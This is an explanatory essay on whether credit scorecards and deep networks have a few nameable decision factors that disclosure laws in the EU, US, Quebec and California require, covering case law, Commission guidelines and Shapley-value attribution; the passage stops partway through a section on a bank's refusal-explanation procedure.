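# Do learned models have a few main decision factors that disclosure rules can name?

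## What do disclosure rules require, and what kind of system must they describe?

A disclosure rule is a law that requires someone to state the basis of an automated ranking or decision. The European Union, the United States, the Canadian province of Quebec and other jurisdictions have such rules for credit, work, online marketplaces and social media. Most are worded as if a ranking or decision rests on a manageable number of things that a person could name, using terms such as "main parameters", "principal reasons", "key factors" and "the logic involved". Deep networks, which learn their own procedure from past examples, now produce more and more of these rankings and decisions. Whether such a network contains anything that matches the legal terms depends on how it works as much as on the law.

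People's rights to an explanation differ between the EU and the United States. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, recounts the case of a woman in Austria who applied for a phone contract that involved a small amount of credit. An algorithm rated her as financially unreliable, and she did not get the contract. When she asked for an explanation, the company that held the data refused, citing trade secrets among other defences, and the dispute went up to the EU's Court of Justice. EU data protection law gave her a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. A lender in the United States would have had to give her the principal reasons for the refusal, which are more concrete.

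The other person opens a social media app in Lyon and finds a stranger's video at the top of the feed. EU law gives him a right to read, in the platform's terms and conditions, which criteria matter most in choosing what people see. These terms give a general description of a system that makes an enormous number of choices for all its users. Unlike the applicant, who can demand an explanation of one decision about her, he has no right to learn why that particular video came first.

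### The wording of the rules

Feed users are entitled to a *standing description*, a single text, published in advance, about how a system treats everyone. An early European example is the platform-to-business regulation, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), which protects firms that reach their customers through marketplaces, app stores, social media or search engines. In the recitals, legislators reasoned that small firms' dependence on these services allowed providers to act unilaterally and unfairly. Article 5 requires marketplaces and similar services to set out "the main parameters determining ranking" and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish the parameters that "individually or collectively" matter most, but neither kind of service has to reveal its algorithm.

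Under that regulation, marketplaces must put the description in their terms and conditions, and a provider that changes its terms must normally give business users at least 15 days' notice. This procedure suits a list of criteria that someone wrote and occasionally revises, but it suits a ranking model that the company retrains every night only if the main parameters stay the same from one night to the next, which nobody can know without checking.

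Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses the same phrase for disclosures to ordinary users. It covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what a person sees. Platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of these systems and any options users have for changing those parameters. The statement must include "the criteria which are most significant in determining the information suggested" and the reasons for their relative importance. Small companies are exempt.

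The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers couriers and drivers who get their work through an app. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, their representatives and, on request, the authorities which categories of data and main parameters their automated decision-making systems take into account. Platforms must also explain the relative importance of those parameters and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the outcome. This is more demanding than Article 27, because a list of criteria alone does not show whether a late delivery counts for or against a worker.

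Other laws require *reasons for one decision*. The American rules are the oldest and most exact. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The statement must "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", meaning the refusal or similar unfavourable step. The drafters explicitly ruled out missing the qualifying score on the lender's scoring system as a sufficient reason, so they plainly had scoring systems in mind, though much simpler ones than today's.

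The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders who relied on a credit score when refusing credit to disclose the score and "all of the key factors that adversely affected the credit score", in order of importance, up to a maximum of four. A fifth is possible if the number of recent credit enquiries counted against the applicant. Requiring "all" the key factors but capping them at four is coherent if scores depend on only a few factors, or if "key" means the top few. If forty inputs each lower the score a little, a lender can still comply under the second reading, but the requirement makes no sense under the first.

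Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act applies when a company makes a decision exclusively by automated means. On request, the company must give the person "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision" and the personal information used to make it. "Led to" is causal, as is "adversely affected" in the American statute.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was added late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). The consumer group BEUC counts it as a success of its own lobbying. The article applies to high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including software for assessing creditworthiness and for hiring. Under the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, an affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses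 the system. These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Neither requirement refers to the inside of the model. For example, a bank could describe the system's role by explaining that a score below some threshold sends the file to a loan officer.

A last group of laws uses the word *logic*. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the Austrian applicant relied, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and about its significance and likely consequences for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this right works alongside Article 22, under which people may refuse to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, they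 may demand human intervention and contest the result. The Court of Justice has interpreted "the logic involved" to include an explanation of the particular decision, although the phrase alone could mean a general description of the system. This interpretation brings the provision close to the rules on reasons.

California's regulations on automated decision-making, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, use the word in a similar way. A consumer may ask a business about the logic of a technology it used to make a significant decision about, for example, housing, employment or lending. The answer must let the consumer understand how the technology processed their personal information to produce an output about them. One way to do that is to supply the parameters behind the output. The underlying privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial law already covers, so federal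 rules still govern many credit refusals in California.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-business regulation, Art. 5 | Marketplaces and search engines: main parameters, to businesses | In force; Commission has proposed repeal |
| Digital Services Act, Art. 27 | Platforms: main parameters, to users | In application since February 2024 |
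| Platform Work Directive, Art. 9 | Labour platforms: main parameters, to workers | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
| Regulation B (US) | Lenders: principal reasons, to refused applicants | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Lenders using a score: up to four key factors | In force |
| Quebec, s. 12.1 | Companies: principal factors and parameters, on request | In force since September 2023 |
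| AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployers: main elements of the decision, on request | In application since 2 August 2026, with little or no practical reach before 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Data controllers: the logic involved, on request | In application since May 2018; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| California regulations | Businesses: logic of the technology, on request | In force since January 2026; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

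The European Commission wants to repeal the platform-to-business regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, a law firm's summary, lists it among four instruments to be expressly repealed and describes the repeals as consolidation, with no retreat from the laws' objectives. The Digital Markets Act uses the regulation's definition of a search engine, as Göhsl (2026) pointed out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, so legislators would have to amend that act before repealing the regulation.

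The regulation has not yet been repealed. National governments settled their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks with the European Parliament were still to come. The phrase "main parameters" would remain in EU law after a repeal, since the Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive both use it.

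The same package would amend the GDPR, which could affect people who use its access rights to find out how an algorithm treats them, as Uber drivers have done to defend their rights at work. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reported in mid-November that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data protection. For now, the wording of Article 15(1)(h) is unchanged.

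The start date of Article 86 is the hardest to determine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts the article's practical start at 2 December 2027, along with the other rules on high-risk systems. However, the separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the postponed provisions, so it fell under the general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that date for the act as a whole.

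But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a right that depends on that classification has little effect before December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the postponement does not cover the list. The first argument looks stronger, though a court may have to decide the question.

The right may take effect slowly even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market only if the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps using a credit model from 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Since the GDPR covers fully automated decisions,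 Article 86 will probably matter most when an employee makes the decision using a model's score.

In the United States, the official guidance has changed, but Regulation B still requires specific and principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued two policy statements on complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency said that lenders may not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason does not accurately describe why they refused. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. As a result, lenders lost an official interpretation of the regulation, and applicants lost a convenient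 text to cite.

Colorado's rule is the least settled. Its 2024 AI act included a duty to state the principal reason or reasons for an adverse decision in areas such as lending and employment. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect and have since revised it.

### How a scorecard works

Regulation B's reference to a "qualifying score" points to the kind of system that lenders had when these rules took shape. A scorecard is a table. Each row is an input feature, meaning a piece of data about the applicant, and each band of values earns a fixed number of points. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. An invented example, smaller than any real one:

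| Input feature | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | Over 70%: 10 | 30–70%: 35 | Under 30%: 60 |
| Missed payments in two years | Two or more: 5 | One: 40 | None: 75 |
| Length of credit history | Under 3 years: 15 | 3–10 years: 35 | Over 10 years: 55 |
| Annual income | Under 25,000: 15 | 25,000–50,000: 30 | Over 50,000: 40 |

Suppose the pass mark is 150 and an applicant uses 80% of her card limit, has missed one payment, has a five-year history and earns 40,000. She scores 10 + 40 + 35 + 30 = 115, so the lender refuses her. The score is p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + p₃(x₃) + p₄(x₄), where xⱼ is the applicant's value on feature j and pⱼ is the row of the table that turns it into points. Analysts usually set the points by fitting a statistical model to past loans, so a scorecard can also be learned from data.

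This system is easy to describe because it adds up points, and the points for each feature don't depend on the other features. If this applicant paid her card down below 30% of the limit, she would gain exactly 50 points and pass with 165. Anyone else who moved between the same two bands would also gain exactly 50. "High use of available credit" therefore refers to one row of the table, and a clerk can check that row's effect by hand.

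### How a deep network works

A deep network starts from the same sort of inputs, converted into numbers, and passes them through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a number of its own, adds up the results, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

(The last step has other versions, but this one is common.) The multipliers w are the network's weights. The outputs of the first layer become the inputs of the second, which has its own weights, and so on up to a final unit that outputs, for example, the probability that a borrower will default or that a user will finish a video. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs past cases through the network, measures how wrong the predictions are, and adjusts every weight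 slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A single neuron can lower a score only when two factors occur together, which a plain scorecard cannot do. Let u be 1 if the applicant's card is nearly full and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 if she has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neuron's output is h = max(0, u + m − 1) and the final score is 160 − 60h, with the pass mark still at 150. An applicant with a nearly full card or a missed payment, but not both, scores 160 and passes. An applicant with both scores 100 and fails.

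This is an interaction, an effect of one factor that depends on the value of another. The 60 points come from the card and the missed payment together, and the arithmetic doesn't divide them between the two. A scorecard designer could add a row for the combination. But 30 input features make 435 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three, and a network can learn any of them in training without its makers knowing which.

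A model's size also makes it harder to describe. The invented scorecard has 12 numbers. A small network with 30 inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and a single output has 13,100 weights and 201 constants. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

A weight's effect varies from one applicant to another, so it can't be read like a row of points. The weight that connects card use to the seventeenth neuron has no effect on an applicant for whom that neuron outputs zero. For everyone else, its effect depends on the weights in later layers. An engineer can calculate exactly how much a small change in one input would move the output for one applicant by multiplying through the neurons that are active in her case. For the next applicant, a different set of neurons may be active, and the figures change.

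Many lenders still use scorecards or large collections of decision trees instead of deep networks. The tree collections also contain interactions but are easier to analyse. Deep networks are standard for ranking social media feeds, where the inputs include text, images and long records of past behaviour.

In systems like those, the combined outputs of the neurons often come to track properties that no one supplied. A network trained to predict which posts people will read may develop a pattern of activity that grows stronger for posts about football, or for angry ones, although no column in its data is labelled "football" or "angry". Such a property is an internal feature. Unlike an input feature, which a person chose and labelled, it has no name until a researcher finds it and proposes one, and the researcher may get it wrong. When a platform lists "your interest in a topic" among its criteria,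 the phrase might refer to a labelled input, an internal feature, or only a product manager's idea of what the network does.

### Two meanings of "parameter"

In European law, a "main parameter" is something like price, customer ratings or the age of a post, which a reader can recognise and perhaps do something about. In a recital to the platform-to-business regulation, the term covers general criteria, processes, specific signals built into algorithms, and other mechanisms that adjust or demote a result. Engineers use "parameters" to mean the learned numbers, of which the small network above has 13,301. Publishing those would produce a list of decimals of no use to a hotel owner or a courier.

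The two senses nearly coincide in a scorecard. Each learned number sits in a row labelled with a criterion, so a company could meet most of the rules quoted above by printing the table or the relevant part of it. The two senses differ much more in a deep network. Calling card use a main parameter of the 13,301-number network is a claim about the joint effect of thousands of weights, over some range of applicants and compared with some alternative. The claim may well be true, but it can't be read directly from the model, so somebody has to choose a method for working it out.

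## What must be true of a system for a short list of factors to be accurate?

A method for finding a model's main factors can succeed only if the model has some. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of high card use and a missed payment. That list is accurate in the strongest sense only if the factors behind the refusal are few, separable, stable, nameable and operative. The invented four-row scorecard meets all five conditions. Other systems, some very simple, fail one condition but meet most or all of the others.

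### The five conditions

Factors are *few* if a handful of them account for most of the outcome. Imagine a lender that asks 400 yes-or-no questions, gives one point for each good answer and requires 250 points. An applicant with 230 points has lost one point on each of 170 questions. A denial letter that lists four reasons accounts for four of those points, and if she fixed all four she would still be 16 short. Her denial has no principal reasons, even though the system is simple and open enough for a clerk to check every answer.

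Factors are *separable* if the effect of each doesn't depend on the values of the others. The factors in a scorecard are separable because the score is the sum of the points from each row. Now suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Moving the left switch up turns the light on if the right one is down, and off if the right one is up, so the switches are not separable. If a and b are the switch positions, with 1 for up and 0 for down, the light's state is a + b − 2ab, where the last term depends on both switches. If the right switch is up half the time, the left switch has an average effect of zero, even though flipping it always changes the light. "The left switch is up" is therefore a poor explanation of why the light is on.

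A list is *stable* if its top factors stay the same for all the people and the whole period the statement is meant to cover. A job site might change its ranking rule every night based on the previous day's clicks, so that pay matters most on Monday and distance on Tuesday. Any list in its terms and conditions would then be accurate for only one day. The reasons a lender gives for a single refusal only have to be accurate for that refusal, but the lender may have a newer model by the time the applicant acts on them and applies again.

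To be *nameable*, a factor needs a short description that tells readers what the system responds to. For example, a fruit-sorting machine trained on photographs of good and bad apples might reject apples with a pattern of blotches that packers have no word for. If the manager calls the pattern "bruising", that fits most of the rejected apples, but some of them aren't bruised, and some bruised apples get through. The machine may have a single factor that never changes, in which case the only problem is that packers have no word for it.

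Finally, a factor is *operative* if it helps produce the output. Suppose a college tells rejected applicants that their essays were weak, but its software ranks applicants on grades alone. The essay marks are not operative, because nobody could have got in by writing a better essay. They would still predict most of the rejections, since students with good grades tend to write better essays, so a statistician who had only the marks and the results might accept the college's explanation.

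All five conditions are matters of degree, and a company can often improve on one by doing worse on another. The lender with 400 questions could group them under four headings, such as "finances" and "home life". The list would be short, but each heading would cover about a hundred small factors, so an applicant who read "finances" wouldn't know which answers had counted against her.

### The Commission's guidelines on "main parameters"

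The European Commission interprets the phrase "main parameters" in its *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020), which run to more than 120 paragraphs. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission's *Platform-to-business trading practices* page also notes, and the Commission wrote them for marketplaces and search engines. But the Digital Services Act uses the same phrase, so they are a natural place for a social media company's lawyers to look.

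In paragraph 41, the European Commission suggested that a provider trying to identify its main parameters could consider "what drove the design of the algorithm in the first place", such as a wish to help consumers find goods that were local, cheap or of high quality. The provider could also consider what would most satisfy its customers. These questions are about the provider's intentions, and a product manager could answer them without running the system.

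Paragraph 47 is much stricter. The main parameters should be "a true reflection of what determines ranking", whether or not sellers can do anything about them. A provider cannot simply answer that artificial intelligence decides the ranking.

Paragraphs 41 and 47 lead to the same disclosure for a ranking formula that someone wrote by hand, because a designer who wants cheap goods at the top gives price a large multiplier. They can lead to different disclosures for a trained network. Suppose a hotel site wants to promote good, well-located hotels and trains a network on past bookings. If the network comes to rely heavily on whether the first photograph shows a swimming pool, paragraph 41 leads the company to disclose "quality and location", while paragraph 47 requires it to mention the photograph.

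Paragraph 41 is probably best read as advice on where to start looking, and paragraph 47 as the test for the result. Providers "could consider" the design, but what they describe "should be" what matters most. The European Commission also cited a recital that requires descriptions to rest on actual data about the relevance of the parameters, and it recommended examining the more unexpected ones. Still, a company that followed only paragraph 41 could cite it to defend its approach. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission invited providers to describe the internal "thought process" by which they chose their main parameters, and to consider what would be most useful for sellers to know.

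The European Commission's guidelines don't require a system to have few factors. Providers with many can sort them into broad categories and discard the peripheral ones. In one of the Commission's examples, a marketplace personalises its rankings by assigning up to 10,000 predefined features to individual consumers. The marketplace should not overwhelm sellers with thousands of features, but it may need to explain that personalisation has a large effect, that this effect depends on consumers' privacy settings, and that paid placement may count for more when personalisation works less well. The last point describes an interaction in plain words, so the Commission clearly didn't think that main parameters had to be fully separable.

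But grouping loses a lot of information. A seller who reads that personalisation is a main parameter learns that two shoppers may see very different rankings, but not how to rank higher for either of them. The example also depends on the parameters being "predefined". The European Commission reasoned that the parameters used for personalisation are "objectively determined beforehand", even if each consumer sees a different result. That is true of input features, but not of a network's internal features.

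Providers also have to describe a ranking that keeps changing in a fairly static text. Under paragraph 46, they can describe regular, foreseeable changes such as sales promotions in general terms. If the main parameters themselves change, they have to revise the description, and the European Commission expressly included "evolutionary" changes that result from "a degree of deep-learning". It based this duty partly on the regulation's use of the present tense, since Article 5 covers the parameters currently determining ranking. The guidelines therefore allow for factors that change, but require the provider to notice when they do. A company that retrains its network every night would need to measure its main parameters regularly, and the Commission left the method to the company.

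Under paragraph 68, providers are to decide whether machine learning is itself a main parameter. This is odd, because machine learning is a way of determining how much price or reviews matter, not another criterion. The explanation suggested by the European Commission makes more sense. It would cover how much machine learning affects the ranking, whether it affects all the main parameters equally, and how often it may cause them to change. For example, a provider could say that price and ratings have been the two most important factors all year but swap places about once a month, which could well be true of a deep network.

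### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Unlike the guidelines, the Court of Justice of the European Union's interpretation of "the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) is binding. The case concerned the Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information was contrary to the facts. If so, the explanation she received was short and intelligible but not operative.

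An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a minimum disclosure. The company would have to reveal which data about her it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. This nearly describes a scorecard, with its rows, bands and points. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

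The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list as a requirement. It held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain the result. The judges found the words "procedure" and "principles" in the Czech and Polish versions of the article. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

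These requirements make sense only if the system has a description that is both accurate and short enough for a phone customer to follow. A scorecard has one, but a deep network may not if its output comes from thousands of small effects that depend on one another, since any accurate description could then be too long. Judges can order a company to provide a description, but the order doesn't guarantee that a short, accurate one exists. The Court didn't have to deal with this problem in 2025 because, judging by the expert's list, the system apparently assigned a value to each factor.

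It is less clear how much causal information the ruling requires. In the English text of the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release is unofficial, but the addition matters because a list of the data used can be accurate even if half of the data had no influence on the decision. The rest of the judgment supports the fuller version. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding "the reasons which led to that decision", which is a causal phrase.

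The judges also said that the Vienna court could, but need not, find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to explain to what extent different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be accurate even if the factors are neither few nor separable. The lender with 400 questions could truthfully say that twenty more good answers would have been enough, and anyone can say that flicking the left switch would turn the hall light off. The data do have to be operative, since changing an input that the system ignores would not change the result. The person also has to understand what the inputs are.

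### "Factors actually scored"

American regulators used the word "actually" in a similar rule decades earlier. The CFPB withdrew two circulars in 2025, but the official interpretations of Regulation B are separate and remain part of the rule. They require a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors actually scored in that system, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

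Lenders therefore need factors that affect the decision and can be named. The interpretations are otherwise quite lenient. They set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, which is a judgement about readers, not models. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. A factor can therefore appear on the list even if its effect changes direction from one applicant to another.

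"Actually scored" is clear for a scorecard, where every factor has a row and every applicant gets points on it. A deep network produces a score only for the whole application, so the lender has to calculate a score for any single input, such as card use, by some method. For a network, the phrase could mean the inputs it received, which would be easy to list, or the inputs that lowered this applicant's score, which requires a claim about causes. The requirement not to omit any principal reason favours the causal meaning, since a list of all the inputs would not show the applicant which ones were principal.

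### Assumptions about people as well as models

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treated these two kinds of explanation as variants of one idea. Both highlight a few features as relevant and leave out the rest. They appeal to companies because they seem to work for models of any complexity and don't require disclosing the model. But Barocas and colleagues argued that the usefulness of these explanations depends on several assumptions that are easy to overlook.

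For a short list of factors to be accurate, a change in a feature must correspond to something a person can do. An applicant who hears that her income is too low may find a better-paid job and so lose her long record with one employer, which the lender also counts. The lender must also be able to compare changes in different features just by looking at how widely each one varies in the training data. But somebody has to decide whether earning 5,000 more is a bigger change than two more years of credit history, and the spread of values among past borrowers doesn't show which would be harder for this applicant. Treating a feature as relevant only to the decision at hand may also be wrong, since working longer hours affects much more than a loan application.

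The remaining assumptions are that the model stays the same over time, has binary outcomes, and is monotonic. Binary outcomes are approvals or refusals, as opposed to, say, a range of interest rates. In a monotonic model, raising a given feature always pushes the result in the same direction, if it has any effect. Monotonicity is a different requirement from separability. A model can meet either one without the other, and the hall light meets neither. A monotonic model can contain interactions, as long as they change the size of an effect and not its direction. A scorecard that gives more points for two credit cards than for none or for ten is separable but not monotonic.

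A lender could have a model that meets all five conditions and still give an applicant advice she can't use, because the assumptions about actions and about the rest of her life don't concern the model. Barocas and colleagues also worried about the power that highlighting certain factors gives the decision maker. This is a serious concern when there are many factors, because a lender with forty contributing factors has a lot of freedom to choose the four that are least embarrassing or least likely to lead to a complaint.

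### What each rule presupposes

The table shows what must be true of a system for a company to comply honestly with each rule, judging by the rule's wording and any official interpretations. Several entries are debatable.

| Rule | Few | Separable | Stable | Nameable | Operative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-business regulation, Art. 5 | No, grouping allowed | Enough to compare importance | Until the next update | Yes | Yes under paragraph 47; doubtful under paragraph 41 |
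| Digital Services Act, Art. 27 | Probably not, if grouping is allowed | Enough to compare importance | Until the next update | Yes | Probably |
| Platform Work Directive, Art. 9 | Probably not, if grouping is allowed | Yes, at least in direction | Until the next update | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation B | In practice, about four | Enough to pick the principal reasons | For one decision | Yes | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | At most four or five listed | Enough to put factors in order | For one score | Yes | Yes |
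| Quebec, s. 12.1 | Enough to have principal ones | Enough to pick the principal ones | For one decision | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Unclear | No | For one decision | Yes | Unclear |
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | No | No | For one decision | Yes | Yes |
| California regulations | No | No | For one decision | Yes | Probably |

Every disclosure rule needs factors that can be named, because people have to read the disclosures. Few rules need the factors to be fully separable, but rules that require a company to rank its factors need something close to that. When two switches control the same hall light, for example, asking which switch mattered more makes no sense.

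### A weak reading and a strong one

Most of the disagreement about these rules is between two readings. On the *weak reading*, a company has to describe what it built the system to do, what information goes in, and how the system turns that information into a decision. On the *strong reading*, it has to name the factors that caused a particular output, such as why this applicant failed or why this video came first.

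Paragraph 41 of the ranking guidelines fits the weak reading, and paragraph 47 fits the strong one. A bank could probably satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act with a weak description. Regulation B is harder to read that way, because a principal reason for a refusal is more than data the lender looked at. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling falls between the two readings. A company must describe what its system actually did, even if it intended something else, but describing the procedures and principles the system applied may be enough, without measuring each factor's influence.

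An auditor can show that a weak description is false without looking inside the network. The company's records may show that the model receives location data that the description leaves out. Or a platform may say it designed its feed to show people what they find relevant, when its engineers trained the network to maximise viewing time. An undisclosed rule that promotes certain posts after the network has ranked them would also make the description false. A weak description can also mislead even when it is true. If a bank lists income among the data it considers, that is true even if the network has learned to ignore income.

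Testing a strong statement requires access to the model, so that the tester can change an input and rerun the case. If a lender names card use and a missed payment, the tester can change each of them for that applicant. If the score doesn't move, the factor probably wasn't operative, unless the applicant had two factors that were each enough for a refusal. For example, a network might refuse anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent default, so an applicant with both would still fail if the tester removed only one. The tester therefore also has to change the named factors together. If that hardly narrows the gap to the pass mark, too much of the refusal came from factors that aren't on the list, as with the 400 questions.

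The other conditions need more cases. To check for separability, the tester makes the same change in card use for many applicants. If some scores go up by a lot, others barely move and a few go down, no single statement about the effect of card use is true of them all. To check for stability, the tester repeats the measurements on next month's model. Names are the hardest to test, because people have to take part. If a platform says that its network demotes angry posts, volunteers can mark a fresh set of posts as angry or not, and the tester can check whether the network demotes the posts marked angry but not similar, calmer ones.

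A strong statement counts as false if a network does badly enough on these tests. The threshold is partly a legal question, and legislators have given few numbers for it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how many factors a lender lists, but it doesn't set a minimum share of the outcome that those factors must explain.

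## How is a credit refusal turned into a list of principal reasons?

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretations of Regulation B, describes two ways for a lender with a scorecard to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to one of these.

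The applicant who scored 115 on the invented four-row scorecard fell short of the pass mark of 150. The averages in this table are also invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 10 | 40 | 30 | 41 | 31 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 54 | 14 | 72 | 32 |
| Length of history | 35 | 31 | −4 | 37 | 2 |
| Income | 30 | 27 | −3 | 29 | −1 |
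| Total | 115 | 152 | 37 | 179 | 64 |

Both methods pick out card use and the missed payment, and in both cases the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between her total and the average total. But the order differs, because even on a scorecard the leading reason can depend on the comparison group. Many people who barely passed had also missed a payment, so her card use stands out compared with them. Most applicants overall had missed none, so the missed payment comes slightly ahead when she is compared with everyone.

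### Two factors that act together

Both of these methods need a separate score for each factor, which a deep network doesn't produce. In the earlier example, a single neuron lowered a score from 160 to 100 only when an applicant had both a nearly full card and a missed payment. A lender could start from an approved profile with neither problem and turn it into the applicant's profile one step at a time. Whichever problem the lender adds first leaves the score at 160, and the second lowers it by 60 points.

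The lender could therefore attribute the whole loss of 60 to either factor, or split it 30–30 or 45–15. Each of these divisions fits everything the neuron does, so the lender needs a rule from outside the model to choose between them.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a rule for credit refusals. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, averaged the two orders. Let D stand for the declined applicant's value on a factor and A for the approved profile's value, and let f be the model's output, with the card's value written first. The card's contribution is then

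½ [f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½ [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

The first bracket is the effect of the card when the missed payment is present, and the second is its effect when the missed payment is absent. For the neuron, the card gets ½(100 − 160) + ½(160 − 160) = −30, and the missed payment also gets −30. In a model without interactions, the two brackets are always equal, so their average is the same as the result of simple subtraction.

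### The Shapley value

The same rule works for any number of factors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn something together and have to divide it. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival. In a formula, factor k's share is

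φₖ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't contain k, including the empty set. S contains s factors, and v(S) is the total when only they have arrived. The second bracket is what k adds on joining S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before k. Those members can arrive in s! orders, the factors after k in (n − s − 1)! orders, and all the factors together in n! orders. With three factors, k comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, behind each of the other two factors equally often.

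People often justify this rule by pointing out that it is the only one that meets four requirements, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sets out for machine learning. The shares must add up to the whole amount. A factor that never makes a difference must get zero. Two factors that play interchangeable roles must get equal shares. If the total is the sum of the totals from two separate games, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares in those games.

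The third requirement forces the 30–30 split. It is a reasonable principle of fairness between players, but no measurement of the neuron could confirm that the card was responsible for exactly half the loss.

Uniqueness also depends on what v means. In a game, a group of players earns a definite amount without the others. A credit model can't run on part of an application, so someone has to decide what value to give it for a missing factor. Sundararajan and Najmi found that researchers had done this in several ways, with very different results, and concluded that this made the uniqueness argument meaningless as a defence of any one of them. They favoured *Baseline Shapley*, in which a missing factor takes its value from a fixed reference point. Nair and colleagues adapted this version for refusals, using an approved profile as the reference point.

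### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues worked with the *log-odds* of default, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. For example, a default probability of 25% gives odds of 1 to 3 and log-odds of about −1.1. Higher log-odds are worse for the applicant. Analysts tend to build credit models on this scale because effects are more likely to be additive on it than on the probability scale.

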